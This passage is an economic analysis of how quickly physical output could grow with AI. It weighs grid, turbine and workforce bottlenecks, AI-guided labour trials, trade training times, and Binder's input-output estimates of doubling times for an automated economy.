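| Nuclear | 15 | About 9 | Licence and construction, 4 years each |

The reactor gains most because labour takes up most of its timetable. The gas plant opens only about a year sooner.

Robots working in turbine factories could later shorten the wait for turbines. If GE Vernova doubled its output to 40 GW a year, it could clear its July backlog in about three years instead of six. But only a few specialised foundries can cast turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Those foundries would need more furnaces as well as more labour, so output would probably take several years to double.

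Connection agreements would benefit least from free robots. Operators could finish the calculations faster, but developers would still have to decide whether to pay, and landowners could still object to a new line.

### Shortening each stage

Grid operators could connect plants sooner by letting more plants start before the upgrades are finished, as Texas does. Gillett also proposes auctioning places in a fast-track queue, so that developers with customers and permits could overtake speculative projects. MISO, PJM and SPP have created temporary fast tracks, but the operators choose the projects themselves. An auction would use information that only the developers have, such as whether neighbours are likely to object, but it would also favour the richest companies.

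Developers can sometimes avoid a new grid connection by building on the site of a closed coal plant, which already has lines and a substation. Fewer landowners also have to agree. These sites are limited in number, and some lack room for a solar farm.

Turbine makers would expand faster if customers shared the risk. For example, a technology company could commit to buying turbines for ten years, so the manufacturer could pay for a new factory even if other demand fell. Mills reports that large technology companies are already considering paying directly for power plants and transmission lines.

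Transformers would arrive sooner if utilities agreed on fewer designs. US utilities order many large transformers to their own specifications, so a manufacturer can't easily build them in advance or send one utility's spare to another.

Nuclear plants would benefit most from finishing the design before construction starts and then building it repeatedly with the same suppliers and crews. Robots could then repeat work they had already done, and regulators could concentrate on what differs at each site. The first plant would still be slow, and someone would have to order several more before knowing how well the first one had gone.

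## Relieving a shortage with more workers and better guidance

The third premise of the growth argument is that the number of physical workers and the hourly output of each worker both grow slowly. Both could grow faster before robots can do the work. People who lose desk jobs to AI could move into physical ones, and AI could help everyone in physical jobs work faster.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the combined effect in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time and plans the work of whole firms. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and in their summary of the essay they say this could happen "within a few years". They call the essay a rough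 research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

| Source of extra output | Factor | Davidson and Hadshar's basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Their judgement of how many office workers would switch |

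The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

The factor for workers is the top of its range, and it assumes that advice can make an average worker as good as the best one. Some of the difference between workers is strength or years of practice, which advice can't supply. In an exchange that a LessWrong reader of *The Industrial Explosion* passed on, David Manheim objected that if a few workers are many times better than average, copying them would bring a much larger gain. Benjamin Todd replied that studies of output usually find no such extremes. Todd is probably right about manual work, since nobody lays bricks ten times as fast as a competent bricklayer.

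The factor of three for organisations is harder to defend. Top firms often have better machines and staff as well as better managers. If they employ the best workers, multiplying the two factors counts those workers twice. Chad Syverson's 2011 review *What Determines Productivity?* reports a much smaller gap in US manufacturing. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Raising a median plant to the 90th percentile would therefore increase its output by roughly 40 per cent. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that free management consulting raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. AI might give better advice than the consultants did, but a threefold gain would be far larger than either of these increases.

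Whether the manual workforce could double depends on how many people already do physical work. If 30 per cent of workers have physical jobs, as Kording and Marinescu assume, doubling their number would require 43 per cent of other workers to switch. By Barnett's count, however, about two-thirds of tasks must be done in person. Moving every remote worker into those tasks would increase the labour available for them by only half.

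### Guided work in factories and workshops

Four small trials have measured how guidance affects people who work with their hands. Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues tested a headset that marks the next bolt and sets the wrench (*Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, 2025). Eversberg and Lambrecht studied turbine-blade repair (*Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents*, 2023). The other two trials are in *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), which describes a wearable AI assistant, and *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026).

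| Job | People | Speed with guidance | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening bolts | 34 laboratory staff | 5 min 39 s, against 10 min 23 s on paper | None, against 68% of people making at least one |
| Assembly with an AI assistant | 9 | 219 seconds, against 542 without it | No critical errors with it |
| Repairing turbine blades | 10 experienced metalworkers | 21% faster than on paper | Not compared |
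| Assembling surgical instruments | 29 scrub nurses | Faster than on paper | No significant difference |

The headset saved time on the bolts mainly because people no longer had to read the sequence, set the wrench on a phone and write down each result. Fau and colleagues left out data from when the prototype crashed or the headset slipped, so a working factory would probably see some errors.

Guidance helped inexperienced people most. Among the scrub nurses, those new to the instruments gained the most, with a turning point at four to six previous uses. The metalworkers already knew their job, so their 21 per cent is the best guide to what an existing workforce might gain. That gain applies only while workers are following instructions, so if guidance speeds up half of a worker's day by 21 per cent, the worker produces about 10 per cent more.

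A person can also give the guidance remotely. In *The Value of Extended Reality Techniques to Improve Remote Collaborative Maintenance Operations* (2024), an expert using virtual reality directed someone wearing a headset, who finished the repair sooner and with fewer mistakes than people guided over an ordinary video call. Such remote guidance could let one experienced mechanic help at several sites in a day.

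*Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a review, concludes that headsets cut time and errors in assembly and maintenance. But most of the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, and few researchers have measured the output of a whole production line or how much people remember months later.

AI that directs a whole job also has to recognise what the worker is doing. Fau and colleagues avoided this problem by programming the sequence of bolts in advance. For *Pro²Assist* (2026), researchers asked 20 people in smart glasses to make tea, sandwiches and other simple food. An existing small video model identified the current step only 32.6 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but rewiring an old house is much less predictable than preparing simple food.

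### Novices in clinics and laboratories

AI guidance could also let people with little training do work that now needs a specialist. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, gave eight nurses half a day's training in heart ultrasound and up to nine practice patients each. The nurses then did 240 scans with software guiding how they moved the probe, and all were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. A large vein below the heart was clear enough in 78 per cent of their scans, compared with 98 per cent of the experts'. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

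Results were weaker outside large hospitals. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026), ten non-experts used a different program to scan 181 patients in rural Australia. They got adequate images from beside the breastbone in 72 per cent of patients, from the tip of the heart in 55 per cent, and from both in 45 per cent. Wright and colleagues recommend the method when no specialist is available, rather than as a routine replacement for one.

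Neither study compared novices' scans with and without the software. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* did, with 30 operators and 300 scans of the kind doctors use to look for internal bleeding. Guidance raised the share of acceptable scans from 68 to 84 per cent and added about 14 seconds to each scan. An acceptable scan is only the first step in a diagnosis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this point about an earlier heart trial, which did not measure whether patients were diagnosed correctly or recovered better.

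Chatbots have helped novices less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete hands-on biology tasks. Of the 77 people who could use leading chatbots as well as the internet, four completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. More of the chatbot group grew cells (69 against 55 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

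The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, though today's models probably do so less often. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see the work done. A headset that shows the next movement may therefore help more than a more knowledgeable chatbot.

### Years to qualify

Licensed trades take years to enter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* and *Registered Nurses*.

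| Occupation | Usual training | Licence | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Apprenticeship of 4 to 5 years, with about 2,000 paid hours a year | Required in most states | 821,000 (2025) |
| Power-line worker | Up to 3 years of training; most work unsupervised after 3 or 4 | Often a heavy-vehicle licence | 127,400 (2024) |
| Registered nurse | Usually a 4-year degree; a few hospitals offer 2- to 3-year diplomas | Required in every state | 3.4 million (2024) |

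AI tutors might shorten some of this training. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial with 70 medical students, those who practised a simulated operation with an AI tutor scored higher than those taught by a remote expert. In a later trial with 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, the AI-taught group did better than the group taught in person on a computer-based score, but expert judges rated the two about the same. The review *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* finds that AI works best when it helps an expert teach. Faster learning won't qualify anyone sooner, though, if the licence requires a fixed number of hours.

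Apprentices do useful work while they learn, so a trade can grow faster than these training times suggest. Suppose every electrician trained one apprentice at a time, every apprentice finished, and 8 per cent of electricians left each year, roughly the rate in the bureau's projections. The trade could then grow by 8 to 12 per cent a year and double in six to nine years, but the bureau projects growth of only 9 per cent over the whole decade to 2035. Training time alone doesn't explain why the workforce grows so slowly. Employers may also hesitate to commit to a five-year apprenticeship when the building boom could end in two years.

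### How people respond to a shortage

The median wage for US electricians rose by only 1.3 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, to $63,190, while pay for line workers and for all occupations rose by 3.0 per cent. An influx of low-paid apprentices can pull the median down, and the survey combines about three years of responses, so it is slow to show changes in pay. Even so, the figures suggest that the shortage around data centres had not yet spread to the whole trade, because electricians' pay should rise faster than other workers' when employers are competing hard for them.

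US nursing schools have plenty of applicants. Applications to entry-level degree programmes rose by 17.1 per cent in 2025 and enrolment by 7.6 per cent, according to *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026), from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN). Schools turned away 93,176 qualified applications that year, up from the 65,766 AACN reported for 2023. Some people apply to several schools, so the number of people who missed out is lower. Schools mainly cited a lack of teachers, classrooms, money, hospital placements and experienced nurses to supervise students.

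Higher pay for nurses could worsen the shortage of nursing teachers. AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet* gives median pay of $134,920 for nurses in advanced clinical roles, while professors of nursing with a master's degree average $82,762. About 7 per cent of full-time teaching posts are vacant, and in 2024 a third of nursing teachers were 65 or older. AI could take over some lectures and marking, but students would still need patients to practise on and a nurse to supervise them.

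Migration can relieve a shortage sooner, because the workers have already trained in another country. In the year to March 2023, almost half of the people who joined the UK's register of nurses and midwives had trained abroad. But governments can restrict visas as quickly as they expand them, and a nurse who moves from Ghana to Britain doesn't increase the number of nurses worldwide.

### Which office workers would move

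An electrical engineer who retrained as an electrician would go from a median salary of about $125,000 a year to half that, and would earn even less as an apprentice. Someone who makes technical drawings would take a pay cut of only about 7 per cent once qualified. People who have lost their jobs to AI may accept pay cuts they would refuse today, but many would look for other desk work first, or retire early.

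Health and age rule out some career changes. Line workers climb poles with heavy tools, and apprentices may have to pass a fitness test. A 55-year-old accountant who started an electrical apprenticeship would finish at about 60, with few working years left to recoup the cost of training. Other people can't easily leave a city where their partner works or their children go to school.

Workers who do move start slowly, which also limits how much guidance and recruitment can multiply each other's effects. Suppose a firm has ten experienced workers and hires ten newcomers who work at half their speed. If guidance brings the newcomers up to the experienced workers' original speed and makes the experienced workers 21 per cent faster, the firm produces 2.2 times as much as it did before hiring. Multiplying Davidson and Hadshar's factors for workers and recruitment would give a factor of four.

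A more cautious version of their calculation might use factors of 1.2 for guidance, 1.4 for better-run firms and 1.3 for recruitment. The recruitment factor assumes that half of Barnett's remote workers move. Multiplied together, the three give about 2.2. Spread over ten years, physical output would still grow by 8 per cent a year, enough to make the third premise false for a decade. The gain would happen only once, and only where equipment, materials and permits kept pace.

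### Where newcomers could start soonest

| Sector | Work that newcomers could soon do | Work that takes years to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile delivery | Driving, sorting and carrying parcels | Very little |
| Manufacturing | Packing and simple assembly | Repairing and resetting machines |
| Healthcare | Washing and moving patients | Nursing and medicine |
| Construction | Carrying, clearing and basic labouring | Wiring and plumbing |
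| Energy | Mounting solar panels | Line work, running a power station |

Last-mile delivery could take on new workers first, because a new courier needs little more than a driving licence and a few days learning the route. Factories with machines idle at night could add shifts within months if they had enough technicians and materials. Care homes could also hire quickly. US federal rules require only 75 hours of training for their nursing assistants, though some states require more.

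Construction could hire labourers just as fast, but they would soon be waiting for electricians. Where licensing rules allow it, a contractor might use cameras so that one electrician could supervise apprentices at several sites. Energy would gain least from new recruits. They could learn to mount solar panels in weeks, but the finished solar farm would still have to wait for its grid connection.

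## What would happen if machines could do all physical production

Guidance and retraining might double physical output, but after that the size of the workforce would limit it again. That limit would disappear if machines could do every job in factories, mines and power stations and on building sites, because they could then build more machines to do the work.

Binder argues that automating all physical production would remove the main reason for slow growth. A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to run it, and the workforce barely grows. Extra machines are little use without extra workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. If robots could run the second factory and build a third, far more of each year's output could go into expansion. Growth would then depend on how quickly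 a stock of machines could build a copy of itself.

### A two-industry economy

Economists can estimate that speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief, an economist, developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

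Suppose that robots run an economy with only two industries. Factories make machines, including robots, and power stations make electricity. A factory that makes 100 machines a year needs 100 machines to do it and uses 10 units of electricity. Each unit of electricity a year takes five machines to generate. Making 100 machines a year therefore takes 150 machines in all, 100 in factories and 50 in power stations. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 15 of the new ones are replacements and 85 are a net gain, so the stock grows at a rate of 85/150, or 57 per cent a year. New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 0.69/0.57, or about 1.2 years. (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

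With hundreds of industries, the same calculation takes the form

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* lists the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate. The table *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up, such as the factories' electricity. *B* gives the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and *D* gives what it needs each year to replace worn-out ones. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the highest *g* at which all the industries can grow together when nobody consumes anything. The matching *x* is the mix of industries that allows it.

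An economy with a smaller share of its machines in factories grows more slowly at first. If only 30 of the 150 machines were in factories, and the other 120 were in power stations that mostly supplied homes, the economy would make 30 machines a year. Half of them would replace old ones, and the other half would increase the stock by 10 per cent.

### Doubling about once a year

Binder did this calculation for his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using 2017 US tables that cover about 400 industries. He replaced the workers with robots and computers and left every industry's production methods otherwise unchanged. The table shows how long physical output would take to double as he adds costs one by one.

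| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with equipment used as now | Doubling time with equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of about half the surplus | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

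The price of robots matters little. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body, while McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid today. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 1.2 to 2.1 years, with equipment used as much as it is now. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent.

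Most of the output in that mix is heavy industry. Machinery grows from 1.1 to 17 per cent of the economy, and construction from 4.7 to nearly 20 per cent. The result isn't peculiar to the US. With free labour and less detailed tables, Binder gets doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

### The first doubling

Today's economy makes few machine tools and many restaurant meals, so it couldn't immediately grow at the maximum rate, and so Binder also modelled the transition, using 71 broader industries. In his basic version, people keep consuming exactly as much as they do now, and all other output goes into reaching the fastest-growing mix.

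Some industries would double long before others, so the economy would have no single doubling date. Energy is probably the best guide to the economy's overall size because every industry needs it. The next table shows how long utilities, which are mostly electricity, would take to reach each multiple of today's output.

| Output of utilities | Equipment used as now | Equipment used round the clock |
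|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times assume that a new power station starts generating the moment someone pays for it. With construction delays and plausible rates of saving, the first doubling takes about four to five years even when equipment runs round the clock. If people save only 30 per cent of their income and the average delay is a year, it takes nearly seven years.

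Electricity is the slowest to expand of the industries that this kind of growth depends on. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start so small that a modest shift of resources from the rest of the economy is enough. Electricity is already a large industry, and homes and businesses use its output, so there is little to redirect. It also needs a lot of equipment. In the two-industry example, producing an extra unit of electricity takes five machines, while producing an extra machine a year takes only one machine in the factory.

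Doubling in 4.3 years means growing by about 17 per cent a year, whereas forecasters expect US electricity use to grow by about 5 per cent a year. China's generating capacity grew nearly as fast in 2025, by about 16 per cent, though much of the increase came from solar farms, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity.

### How quickly robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar use two rough methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

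- In a year, US manufacturers add value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.
- A humanoid that worked day and night as well as a good worker would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it could pay for a second robot in five months. Building the factories would take longer, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one, because AI would replace the office staff whose pay is part of a robot's price.

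Davidson and Hadshar describe the result as about a year in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another. Its match with Binder's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. That method leaves out the power stations and mines that factories depend on, which are slower to copy. But later doublings could be quicker, since products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

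Robot makers would also need parts and factories before any of this could begin. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) describes a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if humanoid makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could expand 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were strong enough. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting a car plant might take less than a year.

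Other forecasts differ enormously. Goldman Sachs made one in 2024, cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* (2025) gives a much higher one.

| Forecast | Assumption | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Better AI models and cheaper parts | 1.4 million by 2035 |
| Denain and Rivière | A surge in demand at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable", 5–10 million plausible |
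| Todd | Carmakers switch to robots, as they switched to tanks and planes in wartime | Perhaps a billion within five years of the switch |

Goldman Sachs was forecasting the market, while the other two estimate how many robots manufacturers could make if nearly everyone wanted one. Todd's figure is well above the wartime record. According to Denain and Rivière, US fighter-plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War and tank production 4.5-fold. Humanoid makers shipped about 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026. After five years, annual shipments would reach about 11 million at the fighter-plane rate or 114 million at the tank rate.

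If ten million robots, one year's production, worked at human speed almost without a break, they could do the work of about 40 million full-time workers. By comparison, US payrolls include about 15 million production workers in manufacturing and construction. At a quarter of human speed, the same robots would replace only ten million people. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few years. If robots become capable enough, their supply therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the electricity supply.

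### When people keep one task in twenty

All of these estimates assume that machines can do the physical work, and today they can't. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, which is plausible but untested. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace people. He adds that Waymo will need years to expand even though its self-driving cars already work, because factories and regulatory approval take time.

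Binder replies that a few tasks left to people would hardly limit production at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that someone will probably have automated the last task too by then.

The arithmetic is right if the remaining task takes a twentieth of all working hours and anyone can do it. The following table relaxes both conditions and assumes that output needs every task in fixed proportions.

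| Share of today's working hours left to people | Growth if everyone moves | Growth if half move | Growth if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | about 50 times | None |
| 5% | 20 times | 10.5 times | None |
| 20% | 5 times | 3 times | None |

One task in 20 could easily take a fifth of the hours, because the tasks that resist automation may be the slow, fiddly ones. The last column is more worrying. Suppose that robots could do everything on a building site except the wiring, which only qualified electricians could do. Bricklayers and accountants who lost their jobs to automation couldn't help until they had qualified. Even if every electrician took on an apprentice straight away, the number of electricians would take four to five years to double, or longer allowing for retirements. Construction, the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing mix, would have to wait for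 them to train.

In Binder's transition model, growth would use up even the full factor of 20, a little over four doublings, within about six to nine years. After that, growth would again depend on the number of people doing the task and how fast they worked. Binder expects engineers to have automated the task by then, which is reasonable because the reward would be enormous, but it is a guess about the work that is hardest to automate.

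### Delays, queues and permits

Construction delays slow growth because materials and equipment produce nothing while a factory is going up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple one-industry economy to show the effect. If growth without delays would be *r* and every new piece of equipment takes τ years to enter service, the actual rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*g*τ).

With *r* at 0.79, Binder's figure for round-the-clock use, output doubles every 0.9 years without delays. The doubling time rises to 1.2 years with a six-month delay, 1.9 years with a two-year delay, and 2.9 years with a five-year delay. Long delays slow this kind of growth much less than their length suggests, because producers can order more in advance, but they also postpone its start. If every machine took five years to arrive, those ordered on the first day would produce nothing until the sixth year.

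Binder first used one delay for all buildings and another for all equipment. He later used separate delays for each industry, and the growth rate hardly changed. Both times, he counted how long things take to make but not how long customers queue for them. For example, he allowed three months to make a large power transformer, but US buyers wait well over two years for one.

Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy that has been growing fast for years, since its transformer makers would have grown too, but it makes less sense for the first doubling. The transition model limits each industry to its existing capacity, but it has only 71 industries, so a shortage of turbine-blade foundries is averaged in with all other machinery. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* appeared on LessWrong, one reader suggested for a similar reason that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder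 answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but conceded that he could be missing bottlenecks "hidden within a larger sector". His estimate of four to five years for the first doubling is therefore probably optimistic.

Permits are a bigger gap, because Binder's industry-by-industry delays for an automated economy leave out regulatory time. If officials took an extra year over each application, the effect would be like that of any other delay, but a cap on approvals would be much worse. If a country approved new power stations equal to only 10 per cent of today's capacity each year, capacity would take ten years to double and another 20 to double again, however much robots could build.

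Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not to stop it, because an automated economy could be located almost anywhere. If one US state refused, the factories would open in another, and countries that allowed them would become far richer. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly conclude that regulation could prevent a tenfold rise in growth, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. This is a good reason to think some country would eventually allow automation, but a weaker basis for predicting what any particular country would do, or how long the first permissive one would take to build its power stations.

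### Different methods, materials and fuels

Binder's estimate probably understates growth because it keeps production methods fixed. An automated factory wouldn't need offices, car parks or a payroll department. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods might return. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. With such changes included, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This is much less certain than the original estimate, partly because Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far each kind of equipment could be simplified, without measurements to support the figures.

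Metals would slow growth only a little. Miners would have to dig poorer ore, and copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne. Binder estimates that this and the rising cost of iron and other ores would lower the growth rate from 79 to 77 per cent a year. Some materials could still run short for a while. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* calculates that ten million humanoid robots would need about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in magnets, that the world sold in 2024. Mining companies also spend years on exploration and permits before a mine opens, a delay that the higher cost of poorer ore doesn't account for.

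Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and growing the economy to four times its present size would use most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The alternatives need more equipment per unit of energy.

| Energy source, with equipment used round the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|
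| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 1.5 years |

A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little to run a country on solar power, and Binder agreed. Solar without batteries would allow a doubling time of about one year, so storage lengthens the doubling time considerably. A grid with enough storage to get through several cloudy days would grow more slowly than the table suggests. A mix of solar, wind and nuclear would need less storage.

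### Who would want so much

Fast growth also requires people to reinvest much of what the robots make. Rich countries' current saving habits would allow a fair amount of growth. In the transition model, the output of utilities doubles in under six years even if people consume 80 per cent of their income, provided there are no construction delays and equipment runs round the clock.

It is less clear whether anyone would want the extra output. One of Binder's readers on LessWrong asked who would buy a car every other day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened to the builders of China's empty cities.

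Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double three or four times before most people had enough. But people who had lost their wages to robots could buy little of the extra output unless they owned some of the machines or governments shared out the income. Even after most people have enough, he expects companies and countries to keep investing so that rivals don't overtake them. Military competition could use up almost any amount of output while doing little for living standards.

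The calculation gives a maximum growth rate for an economy that has already automated its physical work. It doesn't show when that automation will happen, or whether governments and investors will choose to approach the maximum. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder writes that forecasts of slow growth in effect predict that full automation won't happen, and that this prediction may be right. His work is most useful as an argument against the view that materials or building times would keep growth near its present rate even after full automation.

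### More goods and a better life

Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that GDP depends on. To see how much difference this makes, suppose people spend half their income on goods and half on personal care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Robots then make ten times as many goods, while the amount of care stays the same.

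At the old prices, total output is 5.5 times as large as before. But goods are now so plentiful that their price relative to care has fallen to a hundredth of what it was, and at the new prices output is only 9 per cent larger. Statisticians deal with this by updating the prices every year. By that method, a tenfold increase in goods would make GDP about 1.8 times as large as before. Binder's claim about physical output and the weak-link simulations' results for GDP could therefore both be right.

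GDP is also an imperfect guide to welfare. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses, which people ride, milk and skin. Twice as many horses count as twice as much consumption, so GDP could in principle grow without limit. Yet no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. By the same reasoning, a hundred times as many of today's products might be worth less to people than a few new ones, such as a cure for dementia.

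The two measures differ most in healthcare. Binder writes that whether AI can replace doctors is "irrelevant to how fast this economy can grow". He is right about physical output, but the question matters a great deal for welfare. Trammell notes that societies have tended to spend a larger share of their income on medicine as they get richer, although that share has recently slipped a little in some rich countries. Automated industry could supply hospitals with as many beds and scanners as they had room for, but patients would still have to wait for care if the law or their own wishes required a human to provide it.

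Households might also have to wait to benefit from the boom. GDP includes new factories and weapons as well as food and medicine, so it could grow rapidly while families lived as before. In the basic version of Binder's transition model, consumption stays at today's level while electricity doubles for the first time. He calculates that if an economy already growing in the fastest mix instead reinvested half its output, the goods and services people receive would double every 20 months.
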